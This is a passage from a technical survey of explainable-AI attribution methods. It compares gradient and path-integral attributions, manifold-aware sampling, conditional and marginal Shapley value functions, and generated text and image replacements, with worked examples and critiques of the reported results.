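Ignoring the remainder also loses information. In the same example, an attribution of (½, ½) fails to show that the model x₁ doesn't use x₂. If the two departments disagree, or someone tampers with one column, the three models will behave differently, and predicting how requires the full gradient. Keeping to the data makes most sense when the model will only receive inputs like those it was trained on.

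### The share of an attribution in the tangent space

Bordt and colleagues turned this argument into a measurement. For an attribution E at an image x, they project E onto the tangent space T_x, the directions of natural change, and compare lengths:

share in tangent space = ‖proj E‖ / ‖E‖.

The share is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The three gradients in the example have shares of 0.71, 1 and 0.32.

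For a random vector with d independent and equally variable components, the share is about √(k/d), because the average squared length is proportional to d for the vector and to k for its projection onto k directions. For handwritten digits with k = 10 and d = 1,024, that is about 0.1, so only a share well above 0.1 indicates a connection with the data.

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues built datasets with a known one. They trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into k numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They then fed random sets of k numbers into the decoder to generate new images, and labelled these with a separate classifier. Every new image lies exactly on the manifold the decoder defines, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent space there.

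Estimating the tangent space of the original images with an autoencoder doesn't work for complicated images, because a good autoencoder needs almost as many latent dimensions as there are pixels. Even a random vector would then score close to 1, which makes the measure useless. For harder datasets, Bordt and colleagues passed the original images through an autoencoder, kept the reconstructions with their original labels, and estimated the tangent space from the reconstructions.

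They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input on six datasets: digits at two resolutions, handwritten letters and digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR10), chest X-rays and retinal scans. All four methods beat the random level on every dataset, and the plain gradient generally had the lowest share. Gradient × Input did best on CIFAR10 and on the small digits, where its share was 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad did best on the letters and both medical datasets. The paper says that all three alternatives improve on the plain gradient on every dataset, but also that SmoothGrad doesn't on the small digits.

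SmoothGrad's noisy copies of an image lie off the data manifold, but the average of their gradients is often better aligned with the manifold than the gradient at the image itself. This is probably because the off-manifold components vary more from copy to copy and so cancel out. Alignment is therefore a property of the attribution rather than the neighbourhood, and unrealistic samples can still produce a well-aligned attribution.

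Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the method. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the gradient's share on the small digits from 0.31 to 0.68 and improved alignment on the other datasets too. The reason may be that it shortens the gradient, since an attacker who can move an input by a fixed distance does more damage to a model with a longer gradient. In the table with duplicate columns, ½x₁ + ½x₂ has the shortest gradient of all the linear models that agree on the data, and that gradient lies entirely along the data line.

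With ordinary training on the small digits, the share of the gradient in the tangent space started at the random level, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have a gradient inside the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for more than 49%. Adversarial training doesn't help explain a model already in use, because it produces a different model.

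### Structured maps can be unfaithful

Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of attribution maps without telling them what the maps were.

| Comparison | Average shares | Number of comparisons | Chose the better-aligned map | Chose the other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input or gradient, CIFAR10: which highlights the object better? | 0.43 and 0.27 | 300 | 217 | 36 |
| Tangent part or remainder, digits: which is more structured? | 1 and 0 | 600 | 580 | 0 |
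| Two random attributions of one digit: which is more structured? | 0.38 and 0.32 | 600 | 315 | 143 |

The study is good evidence that alignment makes maps look better, but it doesn't test whether they describe the classifier correctly, since participants judged only appearance. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, because it consists of changes that real digits undergo, but it contains no information about the model. Bordt and colleagues therefore call alignment necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

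Another of their results shows that a ranking can do well on the remove-and-retrain test without depending on the classifier being explained. The test deletes the pixels a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. On the small digits, ranking pixels by how much each one lies in the tangent space beat all four attribution methods, because pixels that vary between digits are informative about digits whichever model one trains.

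It is also debatable whether an attribution must be related to the data to count as an explanation. Bordt and colleagues hold that an unrelated attribution is not an explanation, even if the model responds strongly to the features it highlights. But if a faint, meaningless pattern can flip a classifier's decision, someone checking the classifier's security needs to know that it responds to that pattern.

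### Where the straight path goes

With a black baseline, the straight path of Integrated Gradients runs through darker and darker copies of the photograph. Copies near x may look like ordinary underexposed photographs, but those near the baseline are almost black. If the baseline is another photograph, the path runs through blends of the two, which look like double exposures.

A path that leaves the data can change the attribution completely. Suppose all real inputs lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, and the model is

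f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3(x₁² + x₂² − 1)².

The squared term is zero on the circle, so the model returns x₁ for real inputs. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 1) and the input (1, 0). The straight path passes through the inside of the circle, where the squared term is not zero, and gives attributions of (−1, 2). A path along the circle gives (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, so a completeness check can't detect the problem.

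### Shortest paths on a learned manifold

To keep the path near the data, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace the straight line with the shortest path on a surface learned by a variational autoencoder. Let g be the decoder and z(t) a path through its codes, the compressed descriptions of images. The decoded images form a path of length

L = ∫₀¹ ‖J_g(z(t)) z′(t)‖ dt,

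where J_g is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. The matrix J_gᵀJ_g acts as a metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small step. Here it measures how much a small change in the code alters the pixels. The shortest path under a metric is a geodesic.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Encode the baseline and x, and space points z₀, …, z_T evenly along the straight line between their codes.
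2. Calculate the energy (T/2) Σ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖², which is large when neighbouring images differ a lot.
3. Keep the two ends fixed and adjust the other codes by gradient descent, for at most 300 rounds. Each adjustment pulls a decoded image towards the midpoint of its two neighbours.
4. Accumulate the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is how much an attribution can change when the input changes slightly. The second is infidelity, the squared error when the attribution is used to predict how the output responds to a perturbation.

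| Method | Largest change, pets | Infidelity, pets | Largest change, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noise | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also altered images so that Integrated Gradients would produce a different picture's map while the predicted class stayed the same. On a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged map, Manifold Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 to 0.91, against 0.35 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients. But the attack targeted Integrated Gradients, and they acknowledge that new attacks could target Manifold Integrated Gradients. The autoencoder may also explain part of the stability, since it removes some of the perturbation when it encodes the image.

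Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions rather than on ordinary photographs, so anyone with an existing model would have to retrain it or accept a mismatch. They also added plain black and plain white images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce the baselines. The learned surface therefore includes black images, and the images between black and a dog needn't resemble any real photograph. In one example, the area around the dog's nose appears before the rest.

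The surface is not very restrictive either. Each code contains 9,216 numbers for an image of 110,592 values, so a random direction would already have a share of about 0.29 in a tangent space of that size. Training the autoencoder and computing the geodesics both add computing time, but Zaher and colleagues don't report how much.

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, could supply the manifold instead. The model's score function s guides this process by pointing towards more probable images. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use J_sᵀJ_s as the metric, where J_s is the matrix of the score's derivatives. The score changes little in directions along the manifold and a lot in directions away from it, so paths that are short under this metric run parallel to the manifold. Earlier metrics for diffusion models favoured paths through regions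 of high probability, where images tend to be over-smoothed. The new metric works with a pretrained model, but the paper uses it to interpolate between images and guide image generation, not to compute attributions.

With graph data, one can avoid generated inputs. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) follows the shortest paths through a graph's own nodes and takes gradients at each node's actual features. In tests on artificial graphs containing a known pattern, erasing the features of the nodes this method ranked important lowered the prediction by 0.02 and 0.06 on the two graphs with a house-shaped pattern. Erasing the features of the nodes ranked important by ordinary Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline raised it by 0.06 and 0.04. However, neighbouring nodes can have very different features, and a single gradient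 per step describes such large jumps poorly.

### Avoiding steep regions of the model

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also integrate along geodesics, but they take the metric from the model being explained. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, uses the metric ∇f∇fᵀ, which gives a small step δ the length |∇f · δ|, the size of the change it causes in the output. The method needs no autoencoder or retraining.

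Salek and Enguehard developed their method after studying a classifier for two interlocking crescents of points. The classifier's output is almost flat except at the boundary between the crescents. Points deep inside one crescent get nearly the same output, yet Integrated Gradients gives some of them very different attributions, depending on how much of the straight path runs through the steep boundary. Salek and Enguehard want the path to cross steep regions quickly.

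Their metric alone rarely selects a single path. The length of a path under it is the total rise and fall of the output, so every path on which the output never reverses direction has the same minimum length. The algorithms therefore use stricter criteria. For data with few features, one algorithm links each of many sampled points to its nearest neighbours (15 in the experiments). It weights each link by its length times the average size of the gradient along it, and finds the route with the lowest total weight. For images, a second algorithm starts from the straight line and adjusts the path to balance staying near that line against avoiding large gradients. The published formula for this balance has a minus sign that would favour large gradients, contrary to the text.

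Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, that the absolute values of the attributions should add up to the absolute change in output, so that positive and negative attributions can't cancel. They present a proof that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic under their metric. The linear model x₁ − x₂ contradicts this. The straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is a geodesic, but it gives attributions of 2 and −1, as every path between those points does. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The negative attribution is also correct, since raising x₂ lowers the output.

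The experimental evidence is stronger, but it comes from only 100 photographs and one network. Masking the pixels the method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals. The method took about 840 seconds per image, compared with one second for Integrated Gradients.

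Avoiding steep regions is a different aim from staying near the data. Suppose a lender's model changes sharply at an income of 30,000, where many applicants are. A path that stays near the data has to cross that threshold among real applicants, while one that avoids steepness may detour through combinations of income, age and debt that no applicant has, if the model is flatter there. Guided Integrated Gradients also avoids steepness, by moving the features with the smallest derivatives first. Zaher and colleagues warn that its path may stray into regions associated with adversarial examples.

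Salek and Enguehard point out that keeping a path on the data manifold may hide a model's biases. But a path that follows the model's gradients instead can only be as realistic as the regions where those gradients are small.

### Paths defined by the model's predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of information by the model's output instead of a baseline image. Its reference is the uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. The method starts at x and changes the image until the model's prediction approaches that distribution.

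The method first defines a path for the predictions. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The path follows the shortest arc on that sphere, which is a geodesic under the Fisher–Rao metric. Squaring the coordinates turns each point back into probabilities. For example, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.72, 0.28).

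The method then looks for images that produce these predictions. At each step, it moves the image against a direction v that solves

(G + λI + γ₁LᵀL) v = q + γ₂LᵀL x.

Here x is the current image, and q is the gradient of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next one on the route. G measures how strongly a small change in the image affects the predicted probabilities, and λ keeps the step from becoming too large. L measures roughness, so the terms with γ₁ and γ₂ favour smooth changes and smooth images. The method also limits how far the image and the prediction may move in one step. Finally, it adds up the gradients of the explained class's score along the path and reverses the sign because the path starts at x.

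The path is designed for steady progress in the predictions, which doesn't by itself keep the images realistic. In one example without the smoothness terms, the prediction became much less certain while the image looked almost unchanged, as in an adversarial attack. The smoothness terms are only a rough substitute for closeness to real data, but they have a large effect. On ResNet-18, adding both terms to the Fisher–Rao metric raised the insertion score from 0.347 to 0.492, compared with 0.358 for ordinary gradient steps. The metric without smoothing scored below ordinary gradient steps on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek didn't test smoothing without the metric on the full set of images, so its separate contribution is unclear.

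The path often stops before it reaches its reference. On a scale from 0 for a uniform prediction to 6.9 for complete certainty in one of 1,000 classes, paths for ResNet-50 ended at an average of 2.4, even without the limit on how far the image may move. Adding that limit usually increases the gap. With it, the attributions differed from the actual change in the class score by an average of 42% on ResNet-50 and 1% on ResNet-18. An attribution took 44 to 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

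### Reweighting the straight path

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients keeps the straight path and changes how it divides the credit. At each step, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, take the change in output and give feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for that feature. These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to sensitive features. The temperature τ controls how even they are. The aim is stability under small changes to the input, and the sampled inputs are exactly as realistic or unrealistic as those of Integrated Gradients.

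For a gradient of (2, −1, 0) and the recommended τ of 3, the weights are 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. The third feature receives 16% of the credit although it has no effect on the output at that step, and the second gets positive credit for a rise in output although its derivative is negative. As τ grows, the weights approach equality regardless of what the model does. Attributions with equal weights would be extremely stable but would not show which features matter.

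On ResNet101, the method's largest change in attribution under small perturbations was 0.000086, against 0.010 for the next-best method, an improvement of more than a hundredfold. But spreading the same total credit over many pixels makes every change smaller in absolute terms. When Myana and colleagues measured change relative to the size of the attribution, the improvement was still about twelvefold. Scores that depend only on the ranking of pixels were, on average, just 0.44% better than those of the strongest competing method. The method needs at most about 25% more computation per step than Integrated Gradients, far less than computing a new path would require.

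### Comparing the paths on the same networks

Martino and Tschiatschek compared most of these methods on ImageNet photographs. They included Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path runs from a heavily blurred copy of the image to the sharp original. The insertion and deletion tests also used a blurred image instead of a blank one.

| Method | What guides the sampling | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-19 | Deletion, VGG-19 |
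|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.450 | 0.170 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | Closeness to data | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.433 | 0.190 |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | Avoiding steep regions | 0.527 | 0.159 | 0.490 | 0.118 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Avoiding large derivatives | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.148 |
| FRInGe | Steady change in predictions | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.503 | 0.119 |
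| Blur Integrated Gradients | Gradual loss of detail | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.567 | 0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise around the image | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.522 | 0.113 |

Manifold Integrated Gradients, the only method here that explicitly aims to stay near the data, performs about as well as integrating along a straight line. Its deletion score is slightly worse on all six networks, and its insertion score is better on three. However, Martino and Tschiatschek tested a reduced version with a ready-made autoencoder, only 12 points on the path and at most three rounds of adjustment.

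Geodesic Integrated Gradients beats straight-line Integrated Gradients on both scores on every network, but only its ranking of pixels is usable. Its infidelity ranges from 3,810 to 6,290, compared with at most 0.42 for Integrated Gradients, so this implementation's attributions are on the wrong scale.

Blur Integrated Gradients has the best scores in the table, perhaps because its path resembles the blurring in the tests, as Martino and Tschiatschek note. SmoothGrad has a better deletion score than FRInGe on all six networks, even though it uses noisy images. These results provide no evidence that realistic sampled inputs lead to better rankings. But a photograph with some pixels sharp and the rest blurred is also unlike real data, so the tests also depend on how each network behaves away from the manifold, which Manifold Integrated Gradients tries to exclude.

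## Replacing missing features with plausible values

Masking methods such as LIME and SHAP need replacement values for the features they treat as absent. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for Shapley explanations, lists the usual choices: zeros, the training mean, values from a random record, values from a similar record, or values from a generative model trained to fill the gaps.

Filling in missing features without regard to the known ones can produce impossible records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where a marital status of "never married" from one record can be combined with a relationship of "husband" from another.

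### Marginal and conditional value functions

Let S be the set of known features, x_S their values in the input, and R the remaining features. X stands for a random record from the data. The marginal value function draws the remaining features from the data without looking at x_S:

v_marg(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The conditional value function averages the model's output over records that share the known values:

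v_cond(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the known value is "never married", the marginal version still draws "husband" as often as it occurs in the whole population, while the conditional version never does. The two functions are equal when the features are independent.

The difference is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose X₁ always equals X₂, both have mean 0, the model is f = x₁, and the input is (1, 1).

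| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The functions disagree only in the third row, where x₂ is known to be 1 and x₁ is missing. The marginal version still fills in x₁ with random values, which average 0. The conditional version fills in 1, the only value x₁ can take when x₂ is 1.

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can become known. With the marginal function, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (½, ½). If the table had ten identical columns, the conditional function would give each an attribution of 0.1, although the model uses only one of them.

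### The case for conditioning

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of feature values it was never trained to handle. Two models that agree on all real data can also receive different explanations from methods that use unrealistic inputs.

Frye and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data with 20 features. In a normal record, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features are readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual records, identified the outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions.

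The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal errors arise because the sampling mixes a record of zeros with a record of ones, which creates a new outlier that the forest then detects.

The test somewhat favours conditioning, because its correct answer describes how the outliers differ from the rest of the data. Nobody checked which features the forest itself relied on most.

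In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to use ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data, closely matched these gains. For an accurate model, conditional values therefore measure how much information each feature provides about the outcome.

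This can matter for discrimination. A lender's model may have no input for gender and still treat men and women differently, because other inputs reveal gender. Gender then has a marginal value of zero, but its conditional value can be nonzero.

### The case against crediting unused features

Critics of conditioning object that x₂ receives credit in the example even though the model never uses it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) takes up an argument by Dominik Janzing and colleagues based on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that x₂ is 1 is evidence that x₁ is also 1, but setting the model's second input to 1 doesn't change the first. If an attribution should describe the effect of setting inputs, the marginal function is the right one, because each input to a program can change without affecting the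 others.

The same contrast appears in real data. In the census model of Frye, Rowat and Feige, the marital status column had a larger marginal value than the relationship column, which suggests that the model responded to it more strongly. But their conditional values were equal because the two columns are so closely correlated.

The marginal function measures how the output responds when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone, which is what an engineer needs to know to find out which columns a model uses. The conditional function measures how much learning a feature's value changes the output we should expect. An auditor needs this second measure to look for columns that act as substitutes for gender. Neither function is more accurate than the other, although the marginal result depends partly on what the model does with impossible records.

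Software defaults often determine the choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use the marginal function by default. TreeSHAP also has a setting that follows the splits the trees learned in training. Frye and colleagues found that, on the drug data, this setting gave values roughly similar to the marginal ones, so it does not provide the conditional values.

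### Estimating the conditional values

Conditional values are hard to calculate because few records, if any, match x on several features at once. Frye and colleagues propose either training a variational autoencoder to generate complete records from partial ones, or training a separate network to predict the model's output directly from the known features, with a special value in place of the missing ones.

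The table shows the average squared difference between the model's output for a record and the estimate based on some of its features. The error can't reach zero, because those features don't fully determine the output. On the drug data, the lowest possible error is 0.0436.

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generated records | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
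| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Direct prediction is the most accurate and needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as generating records, but it requires a separate network for each model. The autoencoder can be reused for every model trained on the same data. The conditional average has the smallest squared error by definition, so the high errors of marginal sampling are not evidence against marginal explanations.

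*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness of direct prediction. If every value in a dataset is unique, a single known feature is enough to identify the record. A network that memorises the training data then returns f(x) for every non-empty set of known features, and all features get equal credit however the model uses them. Memorisation is more likely with large networks and small datasets. Frye and colleagues measured their errors on records kept out of training, so their networks had evidently not just memorised the data.

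A simpler approach, used in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), is to find the training records closest to x on the known features and copy their values for the missing ones. The paper calls the results on-manifold, while *MotionBench-XAI* classes a similar procedure as off-manifold. Either label can be right, depending on how close the neighbours are. If they are close, the combined record is plausible, but when many features are known, even the nearest neighbour may differ considerably from x.

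### Weighting by the density of the data

Yeh and colleagues try to respect both the model and the data. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, fills the gaps from a baseline x′ and multiplies the model's output by p, the density of real data at the combined input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) · p(x_S, x′_R).

An unrealistic combination has a density close to zero, so the model's output there hardly counts. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of seven axioms:

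- **Linearity:** combining models or densities combines the values in the same way.
- **Symmetry:** two features have equal value if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat them alike.
- **Dummy:** a feature that affects neither the model nor the density adds nothing.
- **Null:** with no known features, the value depends only on the output and density at the baseline.
- **Efficiency:** the values with all features and with none differ by f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
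- **Set relevance:** v(S) depends only on inputs that share the known features with x.
- **Robustness:** if two models' outputs differ by at most ε/p(z) at every input z, their values differ by at most Tε, for some fixed T.

The robustness axiom rules out the conditional function as well as the marginal one. Conditioning divides the density of each complete record by the density of the known values, so if those values are rare, a region with almost no data can still dominate the average.

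A drawback of these axioms is that the attribution explains the product f · p instead of f. Suppose that in the duplicate-feature example both features equal −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the baseline is (0, 0). The mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, so f · p is zero there. At (1, 1) it is ⅓, and each feature receives ⅙. The unused feature x₂ therefore still gets half the credit, and the total is ⅓ even though the output rose by 1. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because the density depends on x₂. Even for a model that always returns 1, some attributions are non-zero if x is more or less common than the baseline.

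Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme case. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and the model is exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2), so multiplying it by the model cancels x₁. As a result, x₁ gets no credit, even though it alone determines the output.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial mixtures of input and baseline. If the classifier gives a record a probability c of being real, its density is proportional to c/(1 − c), so a record with c = 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with c = 0.5. In their census experiment they kept c between 0.01 and 0.99, so even an impossible record retains a little weight.

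This classifier took 74 seconds to train on 50 classes of ImageNet, while the network that predicts conditional values directly took 2,976. On the deletion test, where lower is better, Joint Baseline Shapley scored 0.549 when measured on the model's output for 50 images, behind the same baseline without density weights (0.504) and slightly ahead of the conditional version (0.556). It came first when the score used f · p, the quantity it is designed to explain. It also did best on a test that compares the attributions of random groups of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are removed, with a rank correlation of 0.18 against 0.13 and 0.12 for the others, though all three correlations are low.

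### Discarding unrealistic combinations

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, keeps the model's output unweighted but ignores inputs outside a chosen region Z. In the usual setting, where changing one input leaves the others alone, it works like this:

1. Fix the known features and draw the others as the marginal function does.
2. Discard every combination that falls outside Z.
3. Average the model's output over the combinations that remain.

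Changing the model outside the region Z cannot affect the result. Z can be all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. In practice, one estimates Z with a variational autoencoder, a density estimate or a classifier trained to recognise altered records.

ManifoldShap no longer guarantees that an unused feature gets zero. In the duplicate-feature example, if x₂ is known to be 1, the only realistic combination is (1, 1), so the method discards all others and returns 1. The attributions are (½, ½), the same as with conditioning. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if Z restricts each feature separately, as a box does, but correlated data rarely have that shape.

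The method does better when the correlation is weaker. Taufiq and colleagues used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns x₁. The conditional attributions are then x₁ − 0.425x₂ and 0.425x₂. At the input (1, 1.5) they are 0.36 and 0.64, so x₂ ranks first even though the model doesn't use it. Across 500 inputs, x₂ ranked first for more than 30% with conditioning, about 20% with a version of Joint Baseline Shapley that averages over baselines, and 4% with ManifoldShap. It never ranked first with the marginal function, which Taufiq and colleagues treat as correct.

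A larger Z brings the result closer to the marginal values but includes more unrealistic inputs. If the data lie on a thin surface, almost every combination of feature values is outside Z, so the result retains little of the marginal values.

### Filling gaps in images

For images, a generative model can paint over the missing part to match its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses this technique in place of grey patches. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) applies it to LIME, whose software normally fills a patch with its average colour. The new version, LILI, uses the inpainting model LaMa and lets the user enlarge the repainted area.

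Inpainting is a form of conditioning, so it shares the problem of duplicate features. If a mask hides one ear of a dog, a good inpainting model will probably draw another ear. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the ear gets little credit even if the classifier relies on it. Enlarging the mask can help by hiding more of the clues to what was there.

Large gaps are also hard for generative models to fill. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to replace the patches that an attribution ranks highest with content from the classifier's second-ranked class. It fills at most half of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often just adds another object. It also avoids scattered single pixels and classes that the diffusion model draws badly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*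 (2022) found visible artefacts when a generative network filled in 90% of the pixels. LIME hides half of the patches on average and SHAP often hides nearly all of them, so both regularly leave the large gaps that these models fill worst.

The choice of inpainting model also affects the explanation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, leaves inpainting out of its comparison for this reason.

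Evidence from path methods also gives reason to doubt that realism is worth the effort. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested Integrated Gradients with generated paths on three image datasets and two classifiers. Straightening the paths while keeping their endpoints did no harm and often helped. The best of the 15 methods overall averaged over straight paths from random noise images, which look nothing like photographs. It ranked first on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. The study didn't test repainted patches, so it doesn't settle the question for LIME or SHAP.

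### Replacing words in text

Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". *Noiser* (2025) notes that small substitutions can also make text unlike the training data.

One alternative is a placeholder token that marks a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses it with large language models and says that it avoids out-of-distribution artefacts. But Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, find that masking produces degenerate outputs in models that generate text one token at a time. BERT, an older type of language model, learned to handle such placeholders in training, but most text generators did not. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* instead blocks the model's attention to the hidden token, so no replacement is needed.

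A language model can also write the replacements. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) first chooses which words to hide, then has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps and leave the other words unchanged. An earlier method, LLiMe, paraphrases the whole text, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which change mattered. LIME-LLM creates 20 texts per explanation, half meant to keep the predicted class and half meant to push the classifier towards another one. It then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

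Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 150 short texts, 50 for each of three tasks. They compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. The score for this comparison is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic language | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
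| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the best score on every task, up to 135% above LIME's. But LIME's scores are suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the result on ungrammatical sentences to broken samples providing no signal, yet a method with no signal should score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 suggests that something reverses the ranking. SHAP, which also deletes words, is a fairer comparison, and LIME-LLM scores 10% to 29% higher than SHAP.

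Some of the agreement with people may also come from the language model. To change the predicted class, LIME-LLM tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong expressions of sentiment. Human readers would pick many of the same words, whatever the classifier does. The language model can also refuse the task. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic texts, probably because of safety filters.

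Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the choice between deleting and replacing words changes the evaluation of an explanation. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They compared the attribution's selection with 50 random selections of the same size per text. The win rate is how often the attribution's selection did better.

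| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

These win rates are for attributions based on the models' attention weights. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold between no evidence for an explanation and weak evidence. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long text damages it badly.

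However, replacement isn't a realistic standard for judging deletion. In the paper's example, it turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". The experiment shows that the result depends on how missing words are handled, but it doesn't compare deletion or replacement with fluent text.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with human judgements on the sentence-pair task. For each of the three models they checked, using about 400 texts, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04, so attributions that matched people's choices were no more likely to preserve the model's prediction. LIME-LLM's better agreement with human readers is therefore weak evidence that fluent replacements give a more accurate account of the classifier.

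## Covering the variation that matters

Suppose a bank wants to explain why its model rejected an applicant who earns 30,000. It runs the model on the 50 past applicants most similar to her, all of whom also earn 30,000. These inputs are realistic and close to hers, but their outputs can't show whether income mattered because income never varies among them.

A sample of applicants who all earn the same lacks coverage, because the model's output could change with income. A larger neighbourhood wouldn't help if it only added applicants of other ages with that same income.

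For a linear surrogate, one can check coverage before running the model. Measure every feature from x, and let

A = Σ wᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

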